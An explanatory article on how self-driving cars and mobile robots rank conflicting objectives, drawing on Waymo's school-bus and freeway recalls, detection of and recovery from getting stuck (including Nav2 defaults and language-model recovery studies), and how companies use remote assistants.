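The same arithmetic is also the best argument for weighted sums. If the stop arm on an empty bus has jammed open, a car that may never pass it could wait all day, while a car that only incurs a penalty for passing eventually leaves. A weighted sum accounts for how badly a plan fails each objective, and it always produces an answer. But it can't distinguish the jammed arm from the child in the wheelchair without another input that does.

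### A strict order

A priority ordering is a ranking that says which objective prevails when two cannot both be met. In the strict form, the software compares plans on the top objective alone and uses the next one only to break a tie. The car's order might be:

1. Don't hit anyone.
2. Don't pass a stop arm.
3. Don't block a bus.
4. Arrive promptly.

If staying and driving past are equally unlikely to hit anyone, the car follows its second objective and stays. It stays for any value of p, so a bad prediction about the bus can't make it drive past.

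This protection depends on putting the objectives in the right order. If the designers swap the second and third, the car drives past whenever it expects to hold up the bus at all. Even at an estimate of 1 percent, the expected delay is 0.2 seconds, so the car goes. With the weighted sum, the car made the same mistake only when the estimate was above 40 percent.

A strict order can also leave every objective below the top one with no effect. Suppose the car could clear the way for the bus by backing into a free driveway, but doing so would raise the estimated chance of hitting someone from one in a billion to two in a billion. The first objective therefore keeps the car where it is, and the other objectives don't affect the choice, even if an ambulance is stuck behind the bus. Two estimates of risk are hardly ever exactly equal, so the first objective would settle almost every choice.

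Designers can deal with this by treating small differences in risk as ties, but that has a trap of its own. Suppose any difference below one in a million counts as a tie, and the car has these options:

| Plan | Chance of hitting someone, per million | Time spent blocking the bus |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 20 s |
| Back up a little | 0.6 | 10 s |
| Back into the driveway | 1.2 | 0 s |

Backing up a little beats staying, because the risks tie and backing up blocks the bus for less time. The driveway beats backing up a little for the same reason. But staying beats the driveway, because their risks differ by more than one in a million. A planner that compares its current plan with one alternative at a time could cycle through these three options forever, which would be another cause of oscillation.

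A fixed cut-off avoids the circle. If every chance below one in a million counts as zero, the first two plans tie on risk and backing up a little ranks first. The drawback is a sudden jump at the cut-off, where a chance of 0.99 in a million is ignored and a chance of 1.01 in a million outweighs any delay.

### Ranking only some pairs

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) define a rulebook as a set of rules that designers rank, though they can leave some pairs unranked. Each rule is a function that scores how badly a possible course of events breaks it, with zero meaning no violation. One plan is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, it breaks some higher-ranked rule less badly.

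Suppose the designers agree that hitting someone is worst and lateness matters least, but can't agree whether the stop arm or the blocked bus matters more. If the estimate is 45 percent and the risk of hitting someone is equally negligible in every case, the plans score as follows.

| Plan | Passes the stop arm | Expected time blocking the bus | Delay to the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 9 s | 20 s |
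| Drive past | 1 | 0 s | 0 s |
| Back into the driveway | 0 | 0 s | 30 s |

Staying breaks the rule about blocking more badly than driving past does. Only a better result on a higher-ranked rule could make up for that, and the only such rule is the one against hitting people, on which the plans tie. Driving past breaks the stop-arm rule more badly than staying does, and it also does no better on any higher-ranked rule. Neither plan is at least as good as the other, so the rulebook leaves the choice open.

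Backing into the driveway takes longest, but it avoids both blocking the bus and driving past the stop arm, and both of those rules rank above lateness. The weighted sum and the strict order would lead to the same choice. The ranking matters most when no plan avoids both violations, for example because another car has pulled up behind.

If the rulebook doesn't rank two conflicting rules, the software must still do something. If it picks the first plan in a list, the programmer who wrote the list has ranked the rules by accident. Staying put or asking a remote assistant would be a more deliberate fallback, though it could leave the car deadlocked.

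A choice that the rulebook leaves open is still useful to the designers, because it shows them a disagreement that a weight would have hidden. They can then rank a pair of unranked rules without reversing any choice the rulebook has already settled, since every higher-ranked rule that justified the choice still ranks higher, whereas changing a weight in a sum can reverse settled choices.

None of these designs protects against a mistake about the facts. If the car's cameras miss the school bus's stop arm, the car scores driving past as zero violation of that rule, so it drives past the bus even when its rules are in the correct strict order.

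### When no plan satisfies every rule

Planners with hard constraints need a procedure for the moment when no plan satisfies them all, and a common one is to relax the constraints in a set order. Suppose the car has another vehicle behind it and five constraints, with the most important first:

1. Don't hit anyone.
2. Don't pass a stop arm.
3. Don't block a bus.
4. Don't stand on a crosswalk.
5. Stay a metre away from parked cars.

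The second and third constraints conflict. Software that drops constraints from the bottom up removes the fifth and then the fourth without finding a plan, then removes the third and finds that the car can stay where it is. It has dropped three constraints when one was enough, so the car may roll onto the crosswalk while it waits.

It is better to add the constraints one at a time, starting from the top of the list. The software finds a plan that satisfies the first constraint, then one that satisfies the first two. When it adds the third it finds no plan, so it drops that constraint and adds the fourth and fifth, which it can satisfy. The car stays where it is, off the crosswalk and a metre from the parked cars, and breaks only the rule about blocking.

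This still treats a rule as either fully in force or gone. If the street leaves room for 80 centimetres beside a parked car, dropping the one-metre rule would permit a gap of 5 centimetres as well. A finer method measures the size of each violation, written v₁ for the most important rule, v₂ for the next, and so on. It then solves a series of problems:

- find the smallest possible v₁;
- among plans that achieve it, find the smallest possible v₂;
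- among those, find the smallest possible v₃, and continue down the list.

The car then keeps the full 80 centimetres if no higher-ranked rule prevents it. The method needs a search for each rule, and five searches of 20 milliseconds would take 100 milliseconds, the whole cycle of a planner that decides ten times a second.

Relaxing a rule also assumes that the planner searched thoroughly. A planner that tries random candidates can miss a plan that obeys every rule, and would then break one unnecessarily. Requiring several failed searches in a row makes this less likely but adds a short delay.

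### Waymo's school-bus recall

In the San Francisco blackout, the conflict between objectives was inferred from how Waymo described its cars. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December 2025, describes such a conflict explicitly, but in this case the cars moved when they should have stayed still. The recall covered 3,067 cars with the fifth generation of Waymo's driving software.

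Waymo's cars had features to keep them from impeding "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. A car that had stopped or was slowing down for a school bus could detect that it might be in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle. It then drove on to get out of the way while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

The features had been in the software for some time without causing this problem, which began with a release dated 20 August 2025 that most of the fleet received in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software in cars waiting at school buses began to classify those cars as impeding someone.

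The worked example shows the same kind of reversal, in which a new prediction changes the choice but not the objectives. Waymo doesn't disclose how its software combined the two objectives. A weighted sum would behave this way if the new predictions pushed an estimate past the break-even point. A strict order with the wrong rule ranked first would also behave this way if the old predictions had rarely included a car blocking a bus.

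The first known case came on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then continued before the arm had folded back. Waymo found it through its own monitoring. In October, its engineers investigated a rise in such events and identified the cause. A safety committee decided on 30 October to send out a correction before the next scheduled release, and the cars received it between 5 and 17 November.

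Waymo's Safety Board decided on the recall on 2 December, after reviewing information that included how often human drivers pass school buses improperly. The company knew of 12 citations linked to its cars passing stopped school buses, dated between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions. It acknowledged that passing may carry more risk of a collision than staying still, but said the cars' systems for detecting and avoiding people kept working throughout.

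The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees vehicle safety in the United States, had already opened an investigation in October after a media report about a Waymo in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes the car coming out of a side street, crossing in front of a stopped school bus near children getting off, and turning left past the bus's stop arm. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* dates this to 22 September, the day of Waymo's first known case, but it is unclear whether they were the same event. When it opened the investigation, NHTSA noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and judged that similar incidents had probably happened before.

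The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The district asked Waymo to stop driving at certain times, and Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask whether the company had done so. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo declined to suspend service and said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient.

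With the new software, getting out of another vehicle's way no longer takes priority over staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on. Waymo describes this as a change of priority, not a return to the old predictions. That is the more durable fix, because restoring the old predictions would have hidden the problem until another update changed them again.

### Did the new order work?

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) covering 2,895 Waymo cars. NHTSA will assess whether Waymo's software fix for cars passing stopped school buses was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the opening document, in which NHTSA refers to "a large number of reported incidents". NHTSA states that "a majority" of the incidents it identified in its earlier investigation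 happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said every car had the fix.

A recall query can lead to a demand for another recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed. Waymo told reporters that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no citations since March.

That a "majority" of the incidents came after the fix is weak evidence about whether the cars improved, because the two periods are so unequal. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, and the query opened almost a year after it. If there were 30 incidents before the fix, 40 after it would mean that the monthly rate fell from 15 to between 3 and 4, while 170 would mean that it hardly changed. NHTSA has kept the total confidential, so outsiders can't tell which is closer. A fair comparison would also need the number of school buses that the cars met in each period.

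The later incidents may also have another cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigators, describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up students. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. No crash occurred.

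Ranking the stop-arm rule above everything except human safety would not have prevented this, because the answer indicated to the software that the rule didn't apply. Five other vehicles passed the same bus during that stop. Education Week (2026) also reported that some security videos show human drivers passing buses alongside the automated cars.

In December 2025, NHTSA requested records that could distinguish between these causes. It asked for the criteria by which the car or a remote assistant decides that the car may proceed despite a stopped school bus. For each incident, it also asked for a short explanation of the decision and a video reconstruction showing the car's planned paths and the predicted movements of others. If the car predicted just before moving that the bus would depart, that would point to the old conflict. A missed stop arm would point to a perception error, and a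 wrong answer from the remote assistant would point to an error by the assistant.

### Construction zones and hand signals

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes a less clear case of wrong priorities. It covers 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a driver. Waymo wrote that a car may enter a freeway construction zone and drive there at speed because its software wrongly prioritises avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" doesn't recognise the zone. The first cause is a conflict of objectives and the second is a perception error, but readers can't tell from this wording how often each occurred.

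The events point to both explanations. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones, which Waymo attributes to a failure to recognise the signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo gives both explanations for those seven cases. It restricted freeway driving on 19 May.

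Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway trips on 25 June. The update improves recognition of construction zones, gives them more appropriate priority over other freeway hazards, and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. Slowing down is useful because it doesn't require a definite detection. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned zones and to let remote assistants do more if a car enters one.

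"Other hazards" is probably too broad a category to rank as a whole. A car about to hit a stopped truck should swerve into an empty closed lane if that is the only escape, but it shouldn't enter a closed lane where people are working just to keep a comfortable distance from a slow van. Any single ranking of construction zones against all other hazards gets one of these cases wrong. Designers could split the rule about other hazards in two, so that avoiding an imminent crash outranks staying out of closed lanes, which outranks keeping extra distance. They would still need a separate comparison for cases where a crash is imminent and there are people in the closed lane.

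The June update didn't end the incursions. On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed two more recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerns closed freeway lanes and lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without collisions or injuries. California had barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways a few days earlier, and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide. Waymo was still working on a software remedy, so it is too early to say whether priorities were again part of the cause.

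The other recall concerns intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it came after a collision in which a Waymo had followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo completed the update on 6 November. Rivers describes the problem as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals.

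Waymo has publicly described the circumstances of that collision but has not given a detailed software cause. One plausible explanation is that the car discarded the officer's command once the officer was out of sight, much as a robot can delete a locked door from its map. Its priorities would then have been in the right order, and the fix would be to remember the command for longer. Another explanation is that the car remembered the command but let a green light or a clear road outweigh it, in which case its priorities would need to change.

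### Who should set the order?

In the school-bus case, Waymo's engineers and safety committee chose the new order of priority. There is a good argument for leaving such choices to them. They have recordings of situations where rules conflict, they can test an order in simulation before using it on the street, and they can correct mistakes quickly. The first cars received the school-bus fix six days after the committee's decision. Legislatures don't work that fast, and they are unlikely to rule on whether a car should stand on a crosswalk or squeeze past a parked van.

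Speed doesn't make the engineers neutral, though. A company gains from shorter trips and fewer complaints about blocked buses, while most of the added risk falls on people outside the car. The same engineers also wrote the faulty order and didn't catch the error before the August release.

The law has a stronger claim to decide which rule gives way when it already ranks the two. NTSB notes that Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its signals on and to remain stopped. Hogan points out in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions* that drivers may also have to disregard posted rules when a police officer directs them to. Lawmakers answer to voters, and a ranking that applies to every fleet makes the cars easier for everyone else to predict. A common rule about who backs up might have ended the standoffs between robotaxis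 in Austin.

Laws often forbid two things without specifying which is worse. If a van breaks down in a narrow street, the car behind it may have to either cross a solid line or block the road. Human drivers and police officers usually settle such cases with common sense, but a programmer has to write an explicit ranking. That ranking may differ from one state to the next.

The best argument for involving the public is that many of these rankings depend on value judgments. Engineers can estimate how much delay a rule causes and how much risk it removes, but they can't measure how many minutes of blocked traffic are worth accepting to spare a child a small risk. The people who live where the cars drive have a claim to help decide that. Austin's school district in effect made this claim when it asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road at certain times. Waymo refused, which left the company's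 own ranking in place.

Public opinion is a poor guide to the details, however. People's answers to imagined cases can depend on the wording, and few respondents would think of cases such as a stop that takes three minutes because a child uses a wheelchair. A majority may also accept risks that fall mainly on a minority.

A rulebook lets different groups share the work of ranking rules. The law can set the order of the pairs on which it is clear, and public bodies can add rankings for the places they are responsible for, such as the streets around schools. Engineers can rank the remaining pairs, within limits that a regulator can check. The school-bus case isn't hard under this division, because the law had already ranked the two rules and the August software acted on the opposite ranking.

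### Should companies publish it?

Publishing the rankings would let outsiders find mistakes before the cars act on them. A transport official or a parent who read that "don't block a bus" could override "stay stopped for a school bus" might have objected at once. Police and ambulance crews could also plan around the cars' behaviour. Waymo has already published one such ranking in its description of the school-bus remedy.

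Companies can reply that a published order helps people who want to exploit it. Someone who knows that a car never passes a stop arm could use a homemade one to keep the car from moving. A detailed order may also reveal the results of years of costly testing to competitors. The concern about exploitation is weaker for simple rules, which anyone can discover by watching the cars, than for exact thresholds, such as how close someone must stand to make a car stop.

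A more serious objection is that the order of the rules alone shows too little about how a car will behave. Waymo's features for priority vehicles were in place before August 2025, but the cars' behaviour changed only when their predictions did. Someone who compared the published rules from before and after the August release might have found no difference.

Companies could therefore publish their ranking of the rules together with results from standard tests, repeated for every release. One test might count how many of 1,000 simulated cars waiting at a stopped school bus drive off before its stop arm folds back. A change in the cars' predictions would then show up in the count even if the ranking stayed the same.

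## How does a stuck robot notice and free itself?

A controller calculates each command from the current situation, so it can repeat an ineffective command indefinitely. Robots therefore need separate software that tracks time, detects a lack of progress and tries something different.

### Noticing a standstill

The simplest detector is a progress monitor, which checks how far the robot has moved within a time limit. Nav2's default monitor, *simple_progress_checker.cpp*, stores the robot's position and starts a clock. If the robot moves more than 50 centimetres from that position within 10 seconds, the monitor stores the new position and restarts the clock. Otherwise it reports a failure.

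A robot that rolls back and forth by 5 centimetres at a doorway fails this check after 10 seconds. But a robot that keeps going back and forth between two distant doors passes, as would a car circling a parking lot, because the check doesn't measure progress toward the goal. A check based on straight-line distance to the goal would catch both, but it would also raise an alarm on a good detour that first leads away from the goal.

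The default settings also require an average speed of at least 5 centimetres per second. In a forum question, *Configuring the progress checker in Navigation2*, ninamwa (2020) described a robot that failed the check when its speed limit was too low. Nav2's *PoseProgressChecker* variant also counts a turn of about 29 degrees as progress. This lets a robot look around without failing the check, but a robot that keeps turning back and forth between two headings can pass too.

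A loop detector records the robot's position, heading and chosen route, and reports a loop when the same combination keeps recurring. If the record included everything that affects the robot, one exact repeat would prove that a program with no randomness will loop forever. A real record leaves out most of the surroundings, such as whether a person blocking a doorway is about to leave, so a repeat suggests a loop but doesn't prove it.

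The detector can also miss slow loops. In *Teaching a Tree to Recover*, Ceder, Freitag and Åkesson (2026) count a robot in a simulated warehouse as oscillating if it reverses heading four times within 5 seconds and has made less than 20 centimetres of progress. This rule would miss a robot that turns round every 20 seconds.

The planner can also report that it found no plan. This may mean that no route exists on the map, that every candidate in a random batch failed, or that the computer ran out of time. Ceder and colleagues treat ten late answers within 12 seconds as a sign of trouble.

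A car waiting at a red light can set off all of these alarms even though it isn't stuck. After 10 seconds it hasn't moved half a metre, its recorded state keeps repeating, and a planner that looks only for ways forward finds none. A planner that counts standing still as a plan never raises an alarm, even when the car is stuck.

Designers can switch the alarm off during waits that have a known reason. Ceder and colleagues do this whenever the robot is holding its position on purpose. *Patronus* (Pal, 2026), a driving system tested in simulation, resets the timer at red and yellow lights, inside junctions, and when a pedestrian is within 10 metres. These exceptions can hide real deadlocks, since a signal stuck on red or a standoff in the middle of a junction would keep the timer at zero. A much longer limit that nothing resets would catch these deadlocks but would occasionally raise a false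 alarm.

### Nav2's recovery sequence

According to Nav2's *Detailed Behavior Tree Walkthrough*, the software by default replans the route once a second in normal driving. Within 4 metres of the goal, it keeps the current path as long as that path is clear, because replanning there can make the robot loop.

If the route planner fails with an error that recovery could fix, the software clears the planner's obstacle map and tries once more. If the controller fails, the software does the same with the smaller map of the robot's immediate surroundings. If the second attempt also fails, the robot performs the first recovery step in the table and tries to drive again. It moves on to the next step only if that attempt fails. The limits on turning and backing up come from Nav2's *Behavior Server* and *BackUp*.

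| Step | Default amount | Default limits |
|---|---|---|
| Clear both obstacle maps | Everything | None |
| Turn on the spot | 90 degrees | At most 1 radian (57 degrees) per second, with a collision check 2 seconds ahead |
| Wait | 5 seconds | None |
| Back up | 30 centimetres at 15 centimetres per second | Collision check 2 seconds ahead, and failure after 10 seconds |

If a step fails, for example because there is no room to turn, the robot immediately tries the next one. After six retries, the software abandons the trip and reports the failure. A robot that completes every step therefore clears its maps, turns, waits, backs up, clears its maps and turns again before it gives up. A new goal ends the recovery at any point.

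How long this takes depends on the kind of failure. If the progress monitor times out each time, seven driving attempts, each repeated once, take 140 seconds, and the recovery steps add about 10. If the controller instead reports that no command is valid, Nav2's *Controller Server* gives it no grace period by default, and the robot may abandon the trip after 10 to 15 seconds. According to Nav2's *Navigate To Pose*, the retries give brief problems such as crowding time to pass, but a person chatting in a doorway could easily outlast them.

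Clearing the maps can make it dangerous for the robot to back up later. Clearing removes false obstacles, such as the trace of someone who has left, but also real ones that the sensors can't currently see. The robot checks the cleared local map for collisions before it backs up, so a robot with no rear sensor could back into a box that it passed earlier and has since erased from the map. Nav2 also has a separate collision monitor that works from sensor readings, bypassing the map and the planners. It can stop the robot for an obstacle that is no longer on the map, but only if a sensor points toward it.

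Short sequences like this can work well. *Self-Healing Visual Recovery for Autonomous Ground Vehicles Using Camera-Only Visual Odometry* (2026) tested a robot that follows a line and sometimes loses sight of it. The robot first turns on the spot to look for the line, then drives back toward a stored position. It found the line again in 87 percent of 119 episodes, in a median time of 3.3 seconds. Like a planner without hysteresis, it tended to go back into recovery right away until the designers added a grace period after each success. But this robot had only lost sight of the line, so it did not have to sacrifice any objective to recover.

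### Getting out of a trap

A robot that backs up and runs the same controller toward the same goal may return to the same trap. In the earlier example of an elliptical obstacle 6 metres wide and 2 metres deep, the robot stops against the middle of the long side, 5 metres from its goal. If it backs up 30 centimetres and tries again, it stops in the same place.

Random perturbation adds a movement in a random direction. At a saddle, almost any nudge frees the robot, but in this trap it has to get 2.7 metres along the wall before its controller will carry it round the end. If it moved 30 centimetres left or right at random each time, it would need about 80 steps on average with the controller switched off, and more with it on, because the robot would slide back after each step.

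A robot that moves at random can be proven to escape eventually if nothing else moves and every attempt has at least some fixed chance of success. If that chance is 5 percent, the robot has about a 5 percent chance of still being stuck after 60 attempts. This chance keeps falling toward zero with further attempts, but the proof gives no maximum time for escape. The random movements should pass through the safety filter like any other command, so that they can't push the robot out of the safe region.

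A robot can also free itself by following the wall, which doesn't depend on chance. In one classic version, the robot remembers the straight line from its starting point to the goal. When it meets an obstacle, it follows the edge in a fixed direction until it crosses that line at a point closer to the goal, then drives on. A robot that follows the wall without remembering the line can circle a pillar forever. At the ellipse, a robot using the line would follow the wall for 6.7 metres and rejoin the line 3 metres from the goal. If the robot comes back to where it met an obstacle without finding a place to leave, there is no route to the goal. Otherwise, it will arrive. This guarantee assumes a finite number of stationary obstacles and exact knowledge of the robot's position.

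A temporary subgoal replaces the real goal until the robot is past the obstacle. For the ellipse, a point 4 metres to the side of the trap would work, since the robot can drive there along the wall and then has a clear line to the goal. If the robot switches back to the real goal too early, it will slide back into the trap. The robot is guaranteed to reach the goal in a finite number of legs if the subgoals come from an accurate map, there is a clear path from each to the next, and the robot can follow those paths. This guarantee no longer applies if the map becomes outdated, for example because someone has moved a cabinet.

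Two identical robots that meet head-on and run the same program can keep making the same move, so the designer has to break the symmetry with something such as a serial number or a coin toss. If each robot tosses a coin to decide whether to go or give way, they make different choices half the time. They need two rounds on average, and about one pair in a thousand is still tied after ten. This works only if both robots follow the rule and the one that gives way has somewhere to go.

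### Asking a language model for a way out

A robot that follows a fixed recovery sequence responds the same way to a parked van, a closed gate and a slow pedestrian. Several teams in 2025 and 2026 used a language model to identify the cause and then choose a response.

Every 2 seconds, Ceder and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna a report of about forty measurements. The model could tell the simulated robot to replan, wait, turn, resume its route, call a person or carry on. They counted a run as correct if the robot reached its goal, or if it called a person when there was no way through. With no recovery, the robot got none of the 20 test layouts right. The model averaged 16.3 out of 20 over three runs, while handwritten rules got 18. A decision tree that the software built from the model's earlier answers averaged 18.3.

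A call to the model took a median of 1.5 seconds, while the tree took a few millionths of a second. The team had written the rules for these particular situations, so the test doesn't show whether a model handles unexpected situations better, which is the main reason to use one. The robot also had unusually good information because the map it used for replanning included the unexpected obstacle.

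The team then replayed each recovery from training, but had the robot carry on instead. The robot had needed only 41 percent of the recoveries ordered by the learning system, compared with 67 percent of those ordered by the handwritten rules. Most of the unnecessary recoveries were waits behind pedestrians who would have cleared the way anyway. Success rates for recovery can therefore be misleading, because some of the robots would have started moving without help.

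*WayFinder* (2026) uses a model to suggest waypoints when a robot stalls. In four simulated scenes, recovery rates were 48 to 78 percent with a 27-billion-parameter model and 26 to 60 percent with a 4-billion-parameter model. The larger model's waypoints led the robot away from a workable path or caused a new problem in up to 8 percent of cases. False alarms also sometimes triggered the model when the robot was only driving around a large obstacle.

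Pal's results were weaker. In 36 simulated drives, the car asked a driving model for an escape plan eight times. Three requests produced a plan that the car carried out, though it didn't necessarily get free, and the other five produced nothing usable. The model typically took 10.9 seconds to answer. The car spent 23 percent of its time waiting for escape plans, or nearly a minute of simulated time per request.

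These delays matter because the scene can change before the answer arrives. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about 2 metres in 1.5 seconds and 15 metres in 10.9 seconds. Ceder and colleagues therefore leave pedestrian avoidance entirely to the fast controller.

Some systems bring in the model more gradually or use it to coordinate several robots. *LG-VLN* (2026), a system for robots that follow written directions, starts recovery only after repeated failures. The robot first looks around, then discards what it had recognised about its target, then explores. It gives up only if these steps keep failing. *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025), a survey, describes a model that breaks a deadlock by choosing one robot as leader and planning its waypoints. *LLMDR* (2025) uses a model to check the robots' planned paths for deadlocks.

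### The Tesla that drove through the posts

In August 2026, a passenger in Austin filmed a Tesla robotaxi driving through a row of plastic posts. Carscoops' *A Tesla Robotaxi Got Boxed In By Bollards* reported that the car was turning right and drove into a corner that the posts closed off to protect pedestrians. Street View images show that the posts had been there since at least February 2024. According to TechRadar's *Tesla’s Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards*, the car crept forward, backed up, crept forward again and then drove through the posts. 凤凰网 reported that nobody was in the driver's seat.

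Carscoops wrote that the car couldn't reverse out, which fits TechRadar's description only if the car backed up a little and then ran out of room. Carscoops also presumed the car had paused because it had detected that it was stuck. The repeated stops suggest that its software had detected something ahead. But the video can't show why the car then drove on, or whether a remote operator intervened, as 凤凰网 pointed out.

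The planner may have misjudged the gap between two posts, or the posts may have dropped out of its map when they were too close for the cameras to see. Alternatively, avoiding the plastic posts may have been a soft constraint, and the penalty for a long expected delay may have eventually exceeded the penalty for hitting them. Only this last explanation involves a conflict of objectives, and confirming it would require the car's logs.

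### Which limits should stay in force?

A recovery routine usually has to do something that the normal planner rejected, so it sometimes has to break a rule. The designer has to decide in advance which rules it may relax. Pal's car may cross lane markings during an escape, but its emergency brake still overrides the escape plan if anything comes within 50 centimetres or a collision is less than 1.5 seconds away. This choice is sensible, but crossing lane markings to get unstuck doesn't fit Pal's own priority ordering, which ranks traffic law above getting a stuck car moving and permits breaking it only to protect people, avoid a collision or make way for emergency vehicles.

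A robot shouldn't reclassify an obstacle as free space just because time has passed. A post that was solid a minute ago is still solid, and people may be standing behind it. But some obstacles are false, such as steam from a drain, and a robot that can never change its classification will stay stuck until the steam clears. New evidence is a better reason to proceed than a long wait. The robot could, for example, look from another angle or ask a person to confirm that the way is clear.

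Escape manoeuvres should also have strict speed and distance limits. Pal's car escapes at no more than 1.5 metres per second. If it reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it stops within about 1 metre, compared with 11 metres from its normal cruising speed. Its escape plans can contain at most ten commands and move it at most 4.5 metres sideways.

Recovery attempts also need a limit, because a robot can get stuck repeating them. In the system Ceder and colleagues built, a safeguard triggers after three recoveries without a metre of progress. But every new route search resets the count, even if it finds no route, so a robot at a sealed passage can keep searching without triggering the safeguard. Resetting the count only when the robot gets closer to its goal would fix this, and the robot would then call for help.

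## What happens when a stuck robot asks a person for help?

A robot that has run out of recovery attempts can call a person for help. In a warehouse, an employee may walk over and move a box. A driverless car usually contacts an operations centre, often in another state, where somebody looks at the scene on a screen and sends back an answer.

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff advise a truck much as a dispatcher advises a human driver, and that the truck acts on the advice only if it can find a safe way to do so. Most of the other replies describe a similar exchange. Suppose a delivery van blocks a car's lane, and the only way past crosses a solid line:

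1. The car stops or slows down and sends a request, with a view of the scene and sometimes a proposed plan.
2. Software assigns the request to a free staff member.
3. That person approves the plan, suggests another path, or answers a question about the scene.
4. The car checks the answer against what its sensors detect at that moment, then follows the advice, delays or rejects it.

As an example of the last step, Waymo's reply describes a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to ride into it. Waymo says the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average. Its cars also send requests when they could confidently proceed, and they resolve the vast majority themselves before anyone answers, as when the van drives off.

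Staff can also do things that the car can't. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, California, and stopped in the traffic lane, a remote assistant called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The student reported minor injuries.

### Advice and remote driving

In remote driving, unlike in remote assistance, a distant person steers and brakes. The table combines the companies' replies with figures they later gave Markey's staff. The delay is a signal's one-way travel time and doesn't include waiting for someone to become available.

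| Company | What remote staff can do | Can they drive the vehicle? | One-way delay, in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information and advice | No | Not given |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve moves outside the car's usual behaviour | No | 100–140, at worst 500 |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | No | 300 to the staff, 80 back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | No | 200 |
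| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | No | At worst 333 |
| Waymo | Answer questions or suggest a path | No, apart from an emergency tool | 150 in the US, 250 from abroad |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the route, or nudge the car forward or back | Yes, as a last resort | Not given |

Waymo's emergency tool lets a specially trained person prompt a stopped car to roll onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo says nobody has used it outside training.

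Tesla's staff can take direct control once the car has stopped or nearly stopped, and can then drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Tesla says in its reply that this avoids waiting for a first responder or a field employee to move a badly placed car. That is an advantage, since people had to go out and retrieve dozens of Waymos in the San Francisco blackout, but a person who drives a stuck car can also crash it.

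Electrek (2026) counts three Tesla crashes in which a person was driving the car remotely. In July 2025, a car in Austin wouldn't move forward, and the safety monitor on board asked for help. The remote driver accelerated, turned left, went up a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 miles per hour. In January 2026, another remote driver hit a construction barricade in Austin at 9 miles per hour. Neither Austin car had passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. The third crash was in Houston.

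The speed limit probably made these crashes less severe, but it didn't prevent them. It is unclear whether the cars' own collision avoidance was active while people were driving. Tesla doesn't disclose how often its staff take control, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate.

Delay matters much more when a person drives the car remotely than when they only give it advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a 2019 paper by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues as evidence that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 miles per hour, a car travels 1.3 metres in that time.

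The concern about delay seems exaggerated when applied to advice. Markey's office applies it there too, but acknowledges that no research has established a dangerous delay for advice. Waymo's signals to and from the Philippines take a tenth of a second longer each way than signals within the United States, and a pedestrian walks about 14 centimetres in that time. The person answering needs several seconds to look and respond, so wherever that person sits, the car has to check the scene again before it moves.

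### Who answers?

Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars, according to the company's *Advice, not control* (2026). This can be enough because the assistants don't watch the cars continuously. Each assistant answers one request, then returns to a pool to wait for the next, which can come from any car. About half of the staff work in the Philippines, but only a team in the United States handles the most complex events, such as collisions.

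Waymo's staff in the Philippines need a local driving licence, and Waymo trains them in the road rules of the places where its cars drive. The other six companies require a US licence, although Motional makes an exception for a few people who can't get one because of a physical disability. Markey's office calls the foreign licences a safety risk but presents no evidence that these staff make more mistakes.

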